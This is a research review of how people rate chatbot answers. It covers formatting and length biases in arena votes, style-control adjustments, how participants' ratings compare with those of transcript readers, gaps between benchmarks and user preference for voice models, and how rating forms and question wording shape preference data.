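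In the most detailed recent analysis, *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes, excluding ties, on French conversations from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Their main analysis covers the 116 models with at least 100 votes each. They measured only the text that was on the screen when the user voted, because some users continued the conversation after voting.

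The table shows the increase in a model's odds of winning when its answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival's. Every estimate controls for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Considered alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% (not significant) |
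| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% (not significant) | 2.4% |

The estimates shrink from left to right because answers with a lot of bold text also tend to be longer and have more headings and lists. The last column uses about 10,000 fewer votes than the others because some language measures were missing. On this smaller set of votes, the estimate for bold text was 20.4% before the researchers added length and language, so the missing votes don't explain why it fell.

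Each of these effects would decide only a minority of contests. Between two evenly matched models, an 11% increase in the odds of winning raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%, and a 27% increase raises it to 55.9%. Even when given every measured feature and the identity of both models, the statistical model predicted the winner in only 64.2% of votes.

Vocabulary variety had the strongest positive association in the full analysis, at 16.8%. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it as the share of distinct words in each stretch of 50 words, averaged over the whole answer. This measure is almost unrelated to length, while the simpler share of distinct words in the whole answer automatically falls as a text gets longer.

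Vocabulary variety may reflect an answer's content rather than its style. An answer that covers more specific points will probably use a wider range of words than one that repeats a general point, and voters may prefer it for its better content. The association was still 13.3% with capitalised words excluded, so it does not come only from names, but ordinary technical terms could contribute.

Length had a weaker association with votes here than on LMSYS's site, at 8.3% compared with 28%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Zilinskas and colleagues used the difference in tokens without dividing it by the total. An extra 200 tokens therefore count the same in short and long answers, although they probably matter more to voters in short ones. Consistent with this, the association was 44.6% among shorter answers and 6.3% among longer ones.

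Formatting also seems to matter more where it is useful. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% better odds on coding requests and 6.1% worse odds on writing tasks. Bold text had positive estimates in eight of nine kinds of task. The exception was translation, where there is little reason to emphasise anything. These comparisons are exploratory because the researchers sorted the requests with unvalidated keyword rules.

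### Formatting matters less in longer conversations

Bold text was much less strongly associated with winning in conversations where the user had sent two or more messages before voting, which accounted for about 11% of the votes.

| Feature | One message | Two or more messages |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text, with other formatting | 30.1% | 7.4% |
| Bold text, with length and language too | 15.8% | 3.1% |
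| Vocabulary variety, with length and formatting | 16.2% | 13.7% |

The changes for bold text are statistically significant, unlike the change for vocabulary variety. The researchers suggest that bold text and headings help voters most when voters have little other evidence about the models. After several exchanges, a voter has also seen whether each model follows instructions and responds to corrections.

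But users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have harder questions or may have found the first two answers equally good. The contrast changed little when the researchers let the effect of formatting vary by subject, so differences in subject matter are an unlikely explanation, but this test does not rule out the other two.

The way the study counted bold text could also contribute. It added up all the bold passages before the vote, so ten extra passages make a large difference after one answer and a small one after five. Vocabulary variety is an average, so it avoids this problem. However, length is also a running total, and its association fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%, so the counting method probably does not explain the whole change.

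LMArena lets users continue a conversation with a new pair of models after they vote. When it included these later votes, the scores of all Google's Gemini models fell and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. The Gemini models' scores fell less when another Gemini model had written the previous reply. Some models may therefore answer better or worse later in a conversation, which could change which model wins regardless of what voters think of the formatting.

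### Emoji, tone and waiting time

The evidence on emoji is mixed, but any average effect seems small. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the coefficient for emoji was −0.004, compared with 0.238 for length. In the French estimate, emoji were associated with about 3% better odds of winning, rising to 11.5% for writing tasks.

LMArena also had an AI model label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, though this figure does not control for which models wrote them. When LMArena adjusted for tone and emoji as well as style, models with a cheerful tone dropped in the ranking, including an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Meta had customised this version to appeal to voters, according to an LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025).

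Tone can be hard to separate from correctness. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, which a simple preference for pleasant answers would not explain. In LMArena's examples, the very negative answer correctly dismisses a nonsense question about Egypt crossing the Golden Gate Bridge, while the mildly negative one is condescending and gets a riddle wrong. Voters may have been rewarding blunt answers for being right, though two examples are weak evidence.

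Waiting time may influence votes too. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs an arena inside a chat application, where users sometimes compare their current model's reply with another's. The ranking formula in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes each answer's loading time, length and markdown. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, even after the adjustment for length. Scale AI suggests that people associate a longer wait with more careful thought, which fits Lambert's remark that a very fast reply may seem less intelligent. But slower models may also give better answers, and the formula cannot fully separate the effect of waiting from that of answer quality.

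### How far the rankings move

On Compar:IA, adjusting for formatting alone produced statistically significant score changes for 87 of the 116 models. The overall ranking stayed similar, but some models moved many places. Mistral Large, a French model that uses a lot of formatting, fell from 3rd to 24th, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. When Zilinskas and colleagues also adjusted for length and language, 36 models moved by at least ten places.

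Small changes in score can produce large changes in rank because many models have nearly equal scores. Only 5.3% of the votes were between two models whose order changed when the scores were adjusted for formatting.

Compar:IA's public ranking uses style control by default. On 27 July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. An expectation that GPT-5.3 will do well is not evidence that the adjustment is correct, though it may make the adjusted order look more believable.

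Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with capability benchmarks, which score models on fixed tasks rather than by votes. They measured agreement with rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and around 0 when they are unrelated. The benchmarks included the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was the broadest, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

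| Benchmark | Models in common | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks in the study, and the full adjustment lowered it on six. Each of these drops could be due to chance, and the benchmarks are not independent tests because they share many of the same models.

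These results don't support the idea that style control brings a ranking closer to real ability, though they don't show that it makes the ranking worse either. They also exclude the most striking cases, GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which were not among the 38 models matched to the Epoch index. In addition, benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding don't measure everything that makes an everyday answer good.

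### Is formatting a bias or part of quality?

Formatting may bias votes by winning them without making an answer better. It may also be a by-product of good answers, for instance if a model that is better at solving a problem is also better at dividing the solution into clear steps. Or it may improve the answer itself by helping people find what they need. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which cues such as headings and emphasis improved learning on average, although those studies did not ask people to choose between answers.

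Votes alone cannot show which explanation is right. Suppose two equally strong models compete 1,000 times, and the answer with more bold text wins 543 times. Voters might like bold text, or they might ignore it while both models use more of it when they have a good answer. The formula would produce the same coefficient in both cases, but subtracting the effect of bold text would remove a bias in the first case and some genuine quality in the second.

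Giving each model its own score does not solve this problem, because the score reflects the model's average strength rather than the quality of a particular answer. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works step by step will be longer and also more likely to be right.

In the French votes, models with higher raw scores also used more formatting (a correlation of 0.60), which could mean that formatting wins votes or that better models format more. Bold text was more strongly associated with winning among low-rated models than among high-rated ones (20.3% versus 13.5%). This difference might mean that weak models gain more from presentation, but it isn't independent evidence because the ratings come from the same votes.

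Formatting can also disadvantage a model for reasons unrelated to the content of its answers. On Scale AI's site, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text because they had not been told to use markdown. Adjusting for markdown alone moved o3 from 9th to 5th. Also adjusting for length and loading time moved it back to 9th, so the ranking depends on which factors the operator adjusts for.

Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that style control addresses the worry that people will choose an answer full of errors because it is well presented. In announcing its factuality ranking, however, Arena defends voters who reward style, arguing that communicating well is part of a chatbot's job. It is more concerned about hidden errors.

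In July 2026, Arena launched an alternative, off by default, that looks for the errors directly. AI agents check the factual claims in a sample of answers against the web, and the answer with the higher average accuracy wins that comparison. These results count for 25% of the combined score, and votes count for the rest. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between how much voters like a model and how accurate its claims are.

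So a popular model is not necessarily accurate, but this does not show that formatting causes the mismatch. Arena did not report whether heavily formatted answers contain more errors or whether voters are more likely to miss errors in them. A ranking based on average accuracy also favours a short answer with one safe claim over a detailed answer with one mistake, even if the detailed answer is more useful.

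### Testing formatting with the same content

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) separated the effect of formatting from that of content in a small experiment. Two people compared 30 pairs of answers that had the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average.

This test is too small to show whether people prefer markdown. Even if all 60 judgements were independent, the margin of error would run from about 44% to 70%. That range is compatible with no preference, an effect about as large as the French votes suggest, or a much stronger one. The result is well below formatted text's win rate over plain text in Google's study, where the wording may also have differed.

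Soumik also gave the pairs to five AI judges. Four chose markdown between 73% and 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. Soumik concludes that the AI judges are biased rather than responding to better readability. The judges with the highest rates clearly chose markdown more often than the two people did, but the human sample is too small to rule out a real benefit to readers.

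A test with about 400 independent judgements would have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 57%. In the French study, bold text had 19% better odds, which amount to a 54% chance of winning an even contest. Detecting that effect would take just over 1,000 judgements, which a large arena could collect quickly. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommended in 2026 that arenas vary the formatting of identical content.

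Voters who compare an answer with its own unformatted copy can easily guess what the test is about. It would be more natural to have two models, A and B, answer a prompt as usual, then randomly show each answer with or without its bold formatting. The four possible versions of the contest have bold in both answers, in neither, only in A's, or only in B's.

An arena can test the effect of bold text by showing voters the same two answers, A and B, with bold text in both, in neither, or in only one. If A wins more often when only A has bold text than when only B does, the bold text must be the cause, since the words are the same. Comparing the versions in which both or neither have it would show whether bold text can change the winner even when both answers are formatted alike, as it could if it affected one answer more than the other. Bold text suits this test better than lists because a program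 can remove it without changing a word, whereas turning a list into prose often requires new sentences.

The same experiment could test whether formatting matters less in longer conversations. If voters rely on formatting mainly when they have little other evidence, removing bold text should change more votes after one message than after several.

Even a clear effect of bold text on votes would not show whether it had helped voters or merely impressed them. To find out, researchers could measure how long people take to find a particular fact with and without the formatting, or plant errors in some answers and see whether formatting makes the errors easier or harder to notice.

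## Do people who chat with a model rate it as readers of the transcript do?

People who chat with a model often disagree about a single conversation with people who read the transcript later, but the readers disagree with each other about as much. The two groups agree better on how models compare on average, at least when the models clearly differ.

First-party raters judge a conversation they took part in, as Arena voters do. Annotators who score stored conversations are third-party raters, because they only read or hear the conversation afterwards.

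This comparison is often confused with two others. One is between live conversations and fixed transcripts. In a live conversation, the rater's messages affect what the model says next, so each rater judges different text. The other is between human preferences and benchmark scores. Chatters and readers could agree completely about a model that does badly on benchmarks, so we can infer little about one comparison from evidence about another.

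### The same conversations, rated by outsiders

To isolate the effect of taking part, researchers have to have participants and readers rate the same conversations. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) did this with 1,920 conversations from an earlier experiment. The original participants had role-played an emotional situation with one of four chatbots, then rated its politeness, empathy and other qualities, and the conversation overall. Three new people read each conversation and answered the same questions. Svikhnushina and Pu also had GPT-4 rate the conversations, using instructions designed to approximate the participants' ratings.

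The table shows how closely each set of new ratings matched the chatters' own.

| Correlation with chatters' ratings | Human readers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual conversations | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Chatbots' average scores | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Rank order of those averages | 0.61 | 0.83 |

Averages match better than individual ratings because much of the noise cancels over hundreds of conversations. But the 0.97 correlation overstates the agreement. Only one chatbot clearly stood apart in the readers' ratings, and a single distant point can produce a high correlation even if the order of the others is wrong. The readers' rank correlation of 0.61 could be due to chance (p = .11). The chatters' ratings also differed between happy and unhappy situations (p < .001), while the readers' ratings showed no significant difference (p = .350).

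Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that reading a conversation is a poor substitute for taking part in it. However, much of the mismatch could be noise. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the readers' agreement with each other about the overall rating was only 0.11. Averaging three such readers gives a reliability of about

3 × 0.11 / (1 + 2 × 0.11) ≈ 0.27

Even a perfect measure of what the readers were judging would correlate with the average of three readers' ratings at only about 0.52 (√0.27). If the published correlation of 0.32 uses that average, it is about 60% of the highest value it could have reached.

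GPT-4's higher correlation also suggests that taking part in the chat isn't the whole explanation. GPT-4 had only the transcript, so the transcript must contain much of what influenced the chatters. Some of the human readers may have read carelessly. The researchers had already rejected a quarter of the submitted work, partly because of contradictory answers or suspicious completion times.

### How much do outsiders disagree with each other?

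*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) provides a better baseline because it compares readers with each other as well as with the people who chatted. Students held 400 conversations with four chatbots and rated them. Other students, crowdworkers and chatbot developers then rated many of the same conversations using the same instructions. The table shows how closely each pair of groups agreed on overall quality, where 1 is again perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

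| | Outside students | Crowdworkers | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatters | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Outside students | | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Crowdworkers | | | 0.33 |

Chatters agreed with crowdworkers slightly less than the outside students did. Agreement among crowdworkers themselves was only 0.29. The one high figure, between outside students and developers, comes from two tiny groups, one of eight people and the other of three. These results give little sign that taking part in a conversation adds much to the ordinary disagreement between raters.

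The groups were more alike in how they compared the four chatbots. When people gave scores, the estimated difference between two chatbots rarely varied by more than 0.2 standard deviations across groups, excluding developers. Developers saw larger differences between the chatbots than the other groups did, so expertise may matter more than having taken part in the chat. The two groups of non-expert outsiders gave the most similar results on some of the more objective qualities, and the researchers recommend outside raters for such qualities.

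*Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup* (Liu, Lange and colleagues, 2023) reports higher agreement in a small check. Chatters marked which of two possible replies were appropriate at each step of a conversation. A few experts later did the same for 60 of the conversations, and their agreement with the chatters was between 0.44 and 0.51. People probably agree more easily on whether one reply is appropriate than on the quality of a whole conversation. The experts may also have been more careful than typical crowdworkers.

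### Outsiders and chatters in PRISM

In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, outside readers gave the PRISM answers almost the same average score as the people who had written the prompts and first scored the answers. The readers' average was only 0.41 points higher (p = .824). The listeners' average was about 7 points above the original scores, so hearing the answers affected the average much more than being an outsider did.

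Chatters and outside readers can give the same average score while disagreeing widely about individual answers. If outside readers scored half the answers 20 points higher than chatters did and the other half 20 points lower, the average difference would be zero. Broukhim and colleagues compared average scores but did not report whether the two groups preferred the same answer in each pair. They also removed sensitive topics, on which a person's own circumstances might matter more.

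An AI judge, GPT-4o, matched the chatters' scores less closely than the human readers did, scoring the written answers about 10 points higher than the original chatters had. GPT-4's correlations in the study by Svikhnushina and Pu do not rule out this kind of error, because adding 10 points to every score does not change a correlation.

### Can readers judge separate qualities?

Developers often want to know whether a conversation was accurate, trustworthy or pleasant, as well as how good it was overall. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers can tell such qualities apart. In the study, 124 people read conversations about film recommendations and rated 18 qualities from the point of view of the person looking for a film. Each of the 200 conversations received about five sets of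 ratings.

Ratings of many of the qualities merged into one overall impression. Satisfaction, trust, intention to use the system and intention to buy formed the most closely related group. Accuracy, usefulness, ease of use and transparency formed a second group. User control, adaptability and attentiveness formed a third. The three groups were also strongly related to each other, which the researchers interpret as a halo effect.

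Humanness and rapport correlated less with the overall impression, but readers also agreed less about them. The average of about five ratings had a reliability of 0.41 for humanness and 0.47 for rapport, compared with 0.69 for accuracy and satisfaction. This low reliability may partly explain the weaker correlations, since noise in ratings reduces how strongly they can correlate with anything else.

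The ratings might merge because of a halo effect or because the qualities themselves tend to occur together. Someone who recommends suitable films is probably more useful and more satisfying to talk to, so even accurate ratings of these qualities would rise and fall together. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by changing one quality at a time, for example by inserting a wrong fact into a friendly conversation and checking whether only the accuracy rating falls.

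The study also cannot show that readers are worse at this than participants. Müller and colleagues had no ratings from the people who held the conversations, and both speakers in each conversation were human.

Asking participants instead of readers doesn't guarantee separate judgements of each quality, because participants' ratings overlap too. In *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026), people rated voice conversations they had just had with an AI. Their overall satisfaction correlated at 0.78 with how well the assistant helped them achieve their goals, 0.77 with the quality of its responses and 0.63 with its naturalness.

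### Why a participant might give a different rating

People who chat with a model know what they wanted from the conversation. Someone who asks for a film recommendation knows whether they have already seen the suggested film, while a reader of the transcript may have no way to tell. Müller and colleagues asked their readers to imagine the user's goals, but readers can do this only from what the user wrote.

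Existing comparisons give this explanation little support, but they don't test it well. PRISM participants asked their own questions, yet their average scores matched those of outside readers. Svikhnushina and Pu's chatters matched readers poorly even though they were acting out situations the researchers had assigned. A better test would compare chatters with readers on both real and assigned requests, and check whether the two groups disagree more about the real ones.

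The effort of chatting could also raise or lower ratings. A person who spent ten minutes on a conversation might rate it generously to feel that the time was well spent, or harshly if it failed to solve their problem. None of these studies separated effort from the other differences between people who chat and people who read the transcript.

Readers might also pay less attention. In the study of evaluator groups, the researchers struggled to recruit students to read and rate conversations, although an earlier project had easily found students to chat with the same bots. They suggest that chatting is more interesting. If so, boredom may explain some of the difference between chatters' and readers' ratings.

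### Are people polite to a chatbot that asks for feedback?

Participants may also be polite to the machine. People usually rate an interviewer more kindly, and with less variation, when the interviewer asks for the rating than when someone else does. In *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether people treat computers the same way. Thirty people each did a task with a text-based computer and then rated its performance either on the same computer, on an identical one or on paper.

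People who answered on the same computer gave more positive and less varied ratings than the other two groups. A second experiment, with 30 people and voice-based computers, had the same result, though each group had only ten people if the groups were equal in size.

The lower variation matters as well as the higher average. If everyone who had a poor experience politely rounds their score up, good and bad systems would get more similar ratings, which would shrink the differences a developer wants to measure.

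Later studies of whether people treat machines socially have had mixed results. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated an early experiment on the theory that "computers are social actors" (CASA) and found that people no longer treat desktop computers as if they were human. According to *One size fits all?*, Heyselaar replicated work that Nass and colleagues published in 1994, so the study does not directly test the 1999 experiments. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), in *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction overestimated?*, used robots in a looser replication of Nass and colleagues' work and also found no support for their hypotheses.

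Age may explain some of the change. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer respond to computers socially, while older adults still do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. The researchers think people who are more familiar with computers have stopped reacting to the machines' social cues.

It is less clear whether people are polite to language models. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that the theory will apply to them because they are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. This is reasonable, since a chatbot can thank the user, apologise and ask how it did, but the prediction is based on older research rather than on measurements of politeness in ratings. If familiarity weakened the effect for desktop computers, it could also weaken it for chatbots.

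Politeness should also matter less in an arena than in an ordinary chat, because the arena's website collects the vote and equal politeness towards both models would not change the winner. A chatbot that ends a conversation by asking "How did I do?" is much closer to the situation Nass and colleagues studied. A developer could test for politeness by randomizing whether the chatbot or a separate survey asks that question.

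### Live conversations and fixed transcripts

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of choosing between chatbots that are now old. In one, people chatted live and picked between two models' replies after every message, and the conversation continued from the reply they chose. In another, people chatted with one model and scored it at the end. In a third, people read two finished conversations, one with each model, and chose the model they would rather talk to.

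The researchers compared a chatbot they expected to win with three alternatives. The table shows how often it won when the question was about general preference. For the scores, they repeatedly drew one rating of each model at random and counted how often each model's was higher.

| Opponent | Live, choosing each reply | Live, scoring at the end | Reading transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model not trained for dialogue | 93% | 71% | 70% |
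| Same model, allowed to give shorter replies | 74% | 58% | 77% |
| Smaller model | 49% | 60% | 56% |

Much of live raters' apparent advantage at spotting a weak model in the first row comes from combining several choices. The 93% is the share of conversations in which the better model won the most replies, leaving out the first reply. Counted separately, the better model won 82% of those replies. If the choices were independent, that rate would give it a majority of five replies about 96% of the time. The researchers suggest that live raters do better because a nonsensical reply is obvious in the middle of a conversation but easier to miss in a transcript.

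The live raters also compared two replies to the same message, while the readers compared two different conversations. When live raters instead scored a whole conversation at the end, the better model's win rate was 71%, almost the same as the readers' 70%. So for the preference question, choosing reply by reply seems to matter more than being in the conversation. This is less clear for other questions, such as which model seemed more human, where the better model won 73% of the time with live scores and 54% with transcripts.

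Live rating had no general advantage in the other rows either. Readers were best at noticing the difference in reply length, which is easy to see when two whole conversations are side by side. The smaller model was hard to distinguish by any method.

Live raters may also give too much weight to the end of a conversation. Their final scores were generally more closely related to their ratings of later replies than of earlier ones. This could also be because later replies were more informative, as the first replies were often just greetings and the better model tended to win more often after them.

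### Do benchmarks predict what people prefer?

Li, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models*, compared user preferences with benchmark results for models that accept speech. They built a platform called Talk Arena and collected 7,500 votes on six systems from 484 paid participants. Participants spoke their requests but read the replies, so the votes do not show which answers people would prefer to hear aloud.

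None of the 20 benchmarks the researchers tried predicted the results well. They measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. The highest value was 0.33. Six systems make 15 pairs, so the best benchmark put about 10 pairs in the same order as the voters and about 5 in the opposite order.

Six systems are too few to show that benchmarks are useless, though. A tau of 0.33 could easily arise by chance between unrelated rankings, but it could also come from a benchmark that would predict preferences fairly well across more models.

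Combining the benchmarks helped a little, and together they accounted for about 30% of the variation in preferences. Only two had a significant positive association with votes. One tested answering questions about speech, and the other tested guessing a speaker's age. Every system did worse than random guessing on the age test, so its association with votes probably reflects something other than skill at guessing ages.

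Voters' favourite was a simple system in which one program transcribed the request and a small text model, Llama 3 8B, answered it, although GPT-4o did best on the benchmarks overall. Most requests did not depend on tone of voice, so a system that processed only the words was at little disadvantage.

The written replies also gave text models an advantage. In a sample of 100 explanations for votes, 31% mentioned the level of detail and only 11% mentioned accuracy. GPT-4o was the only system tuned to answer in speech, and the researchers think its style probably lost it votes among readers. If they are right, the ranking partly reflects the fact that people read answers GPT-4o was tuned to speak. Some systems also replied in a language the user had not spoken, which benchmarks of other skills would not measure.

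### Live voice conversations

Gan and colleagues removed the mismatch in Talk Arena by letting people both speak and listen. Each of 776 participants had a ten-minute conversation with one of seven models, then rated it on six-point scales. Some chatted freely, while others had a goal or asked the assistant to do something, such as book a flight.

Gan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the models' average satisfaction ratings and their average scores on 40 benchmark tasks. This is not directly comparable with the 0.33 from Talk Arena, because it is a different kind of correlation. But the published averages are enough to work out Kendall's tau. Of the 21 pairs of models, 17 are in the same order on both measures, 3 are in the opposite order and 1 has equal benchmark scores, which gives

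(17 − 3) / 21 ≈ 0.67

That is still twice the highest value in Talk Arena, but live speech may not be the reason. Gan and colleagues averaged 40 tasks, which should predict preferences better than any one benchmark. They also tested mostly different models and collected scores instead of votes. Their result also depends heavily on Ultravox, which came last on both measures. Leaving it out lowers the value from 0.85 to about 0.72.

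The gap between benchmark scores and user satisfaction may come partly from how the models sounded. Among dissatisfied participants, 42.8% complained about robotic speech, 18.8% about a stilted conversation and 17.2% about answers that were too long. Only 8.7% complained that the assistant misheard them. Gan and colleagues argue that benchmarks mostly measure correctness, while users care about the experience of talking.

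Their own ratings only partly support this argument. Satisfaction was more closely related to response quality and task success than to naturalness. People may complain most about a robotic voice because it is easy to notice and describe, even if it affects their score less. GPT-4o's audio model had the highest satisfaction, 4.98 out of 6, although it also drew the most complaints about delays.

Giving more weight to the most informative benchmark questions seemed to help. With 100 selected questions, the researchers' predictions correlated with satisfaction at 0.98. They acknowledge that this figure is too optimistic, because each test included six models already used to fit the prediction formula and only one new model.

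Gan and colleagues recorded the conversations, so new raters could listen to some of the recordings and read transcripts of others. Comparing the participants' ratings with the listeners' would show the effect of taking part, and comparing the listeners' ratings with the readers' would show the effect of the voice.

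## Does the rating form change the answer people give?

The form limits what people can report, and rewording its question can shift which option they choose. In one of the two main experiments on this, people adjusted news summaries and photos, and in the other they compared routes in a driving game. Neither asked people to judge chatbot answers. The strongest evidence from real chatbot votes concerns another part of the interface, how fast an answer appears on the screen.

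### What each form records

Suppose a rater thinks answers A, B and C deserve 80, 78 and 30 out of 100, but sees no real difference between A and B. Different rating forms would record that opinion differently.

| Form | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One score at a time | A 80, B 78, C 30 | Nothing, unless the rater's standards drift between answers |
| Choice between two, no ties | A beats B, A beats C | A's two wins look the same |
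| Choice between two, ties allowed | A ties with B, A beats C | How far C is behind |
| Ranking, no ties | A, then B, then C | B is close to A and far from C |
| Ranking with ties and distances | A and B together, C far below | Small differences within a tie |

Many votes can recover some of the lost information about how far apart two outputs are. If raters split 55 to 45 between A and B but 95 to 5 between A and C, the Bradley–Terry formula places A much closer to B than to C. This works only if raters disagree about close pairs. If all 100 raters find A very slightly better than B, A wins 100 to 0 and the formula makes the gap look enormous.

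Voters often choose a tie when the form allows it. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied repeated prompts on Compar:IA, the French arena. When both answers were newly written, voters rated them equal in about four in ten votes. Many of these prompts were simple, such as a request for the capital of France, so two good answers should tie. A form without a tie option would have turned those votes into wins and losses.

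An "I don't know" option lets researchers distinguish raters who find two answers equally good from raters who cannot judge them. Without it, people with no opinion have to invent one, and Ghafouri and colleagues attribute some of the inconsistent scores in PRISM to this.

Layout also affects ratings. Raters slightly favour the second answer when they see two in sequence, and they notice differences in length more easily when the answers are side by side.

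### Six forms compared

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested six rating forms with 360 people in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. They wrote the paper in 2022, so it uses an old language model. Half the people helped an algorithm shorten news articles, and the other half helped it adjust the colours of photos. In each round, the algorithm produced one or more versions, the participant judged them, and the algorithm used those judgements to choose its next settings. After four initial rounds, participants could stop whenever they were satisfied, up to a limit of 20 rounds.

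Thirty people used each form for each task. They did one of the following:

- scored one version on a slider
- chose between two versions, with ties allowed
- scored several versions on separate sliders
- ranked several versions without ties
- ranked several versions with ties allowed
- dragged several versions into slots on a scale from "Terrible" to "Excellent", which recorded their order, ties and distances

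Every form also had an "I don't know" option.

Scoring one version at a time took the most rounds in both tasks. Ranking several versions took longer per round than choosing between two, but for summaries the time per version was about the same.

The rating form most clearly affected how often people chose "I don't know". In the summary task, people who had to rank without ties chose it about six times as often as people who could declare ties. Both groups judged the same kind of summaries, so many people in the no-ties group were probably using "I don't know" to mean "equally good". In the photo task, the no-ties group chose it about twice as often, but that difference could be due to chance.

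Ou and colleagues recommend the form with slots. People reported more ties with it and, in most comparisons, fewer "don't knows". Its fixed scale also lets ratings be compared across rounds. A plain ranking wouldn't show whether the best version in round three was worse than the worst version in round two. When speed matters most, the researchers recommend a choice between two versions.

Slots recorded more ties than sliders partly because two versions in the same slot tie automatically, while two sliders rarely stop at exactly the same number. The extra ties did not help the algorithm. The version of the algorithm that learned from choices and rankings could not use ties or "don't know" answers, so the researchers discarded them.

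The evidence that slots produced better results is mixed. Ou and colleagues compared the rating forms by how highly people rated the versions they saw, or by how much the algorithm estimated people liked them. They conclude that slots did best on both tasks, but their published estimates fully support this only for photos. For summaries, slots beat a single slider but not several sliders or the other rankings, and choosing between two versions had a higher estimate than slots.

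These scores also depend partly on the form. People may place a summary higher on a scale with labelled slots than on a plain slider, even if they like it no better. A more independent measure scored how closely the summaries matched one written by a person. On this measure, only one of 20 comparisons between slots and the other forms was statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce.

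The experiment also did not measure consistency directly, for example by asking people to judge the same versions twice. The argument that ranking is more consistent is mainly theoretical. Someone choosing between pairs can prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A, which is impossible within a single ranking. Because each participant's judgements influenced what the algorithm produced next, people using different forms saw different versions. The experiment therefore cannot show whether changing the form would reverse the order of the same two summaries.

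### Changing the question to suit the algorithm

An algorithm that learns from people's choices has to assume something about how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could get people to choose in the way an algorithm assumes, rather than changing the assumption. Participants learned a game in which a vehicle drives across a grid, then compared pairs of short routes.

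Suppose each move subtracts a point, a coin adds one and reaching the destination adds 50. The vehicle starts 5 moves from the destination. In three moves on route 1, it collects a coin but ends up 8 moves away. In three moves on route 2, it heads straight for the destination and ends up 2 moves away.

| | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned so far | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Total with the best possible finish | −2 + 50 − 8 = 40 | −3 + 50 − 2 = 45 |

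One common assumption, called partial return, is that people compare the points earned so far, so they would choose route 1. Another is that they compare regret, the number of points a route loses relative to the best possible play. If the best possible total is 45, regret is 5 for route 1 and 0 for route 2, so they would choose route 2. If people vote for route 2 because of its lower regret, an algorithm based on partial return could wrongly infer that they dislike coins.

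The researchers tried showing people each route's partial return or regret, teaching them to calculate it, and rewording the question. The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" They changed it to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage choices based on partial return, and to "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage choices based on regret.

The table shows whether each change moved choices significantly closer to the intended assumption, compared with a control group.

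| Change | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number for each route | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, then use another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

Showing people the numbers is only a proof of concept, because a developer who already knew how much people valued each outcome would not need to ask them. Rewording the question is much easier in practice, but its effects were small and hard to predict. In a version of the game with an element of chance, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked 10 people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third way of choosing. The question had no significant effect in that direction, but it moved choices closer to those based on regret.

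The significance tests are also weaker than they look. They compare individual choices rather than people, and each person made about 50 choices, so a few unusual people could produce a significant result. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people in the first rewording experiment because they had misunderstood the game or chosen a route with the worst possible ending. The results therefore describe people who understood the task well.

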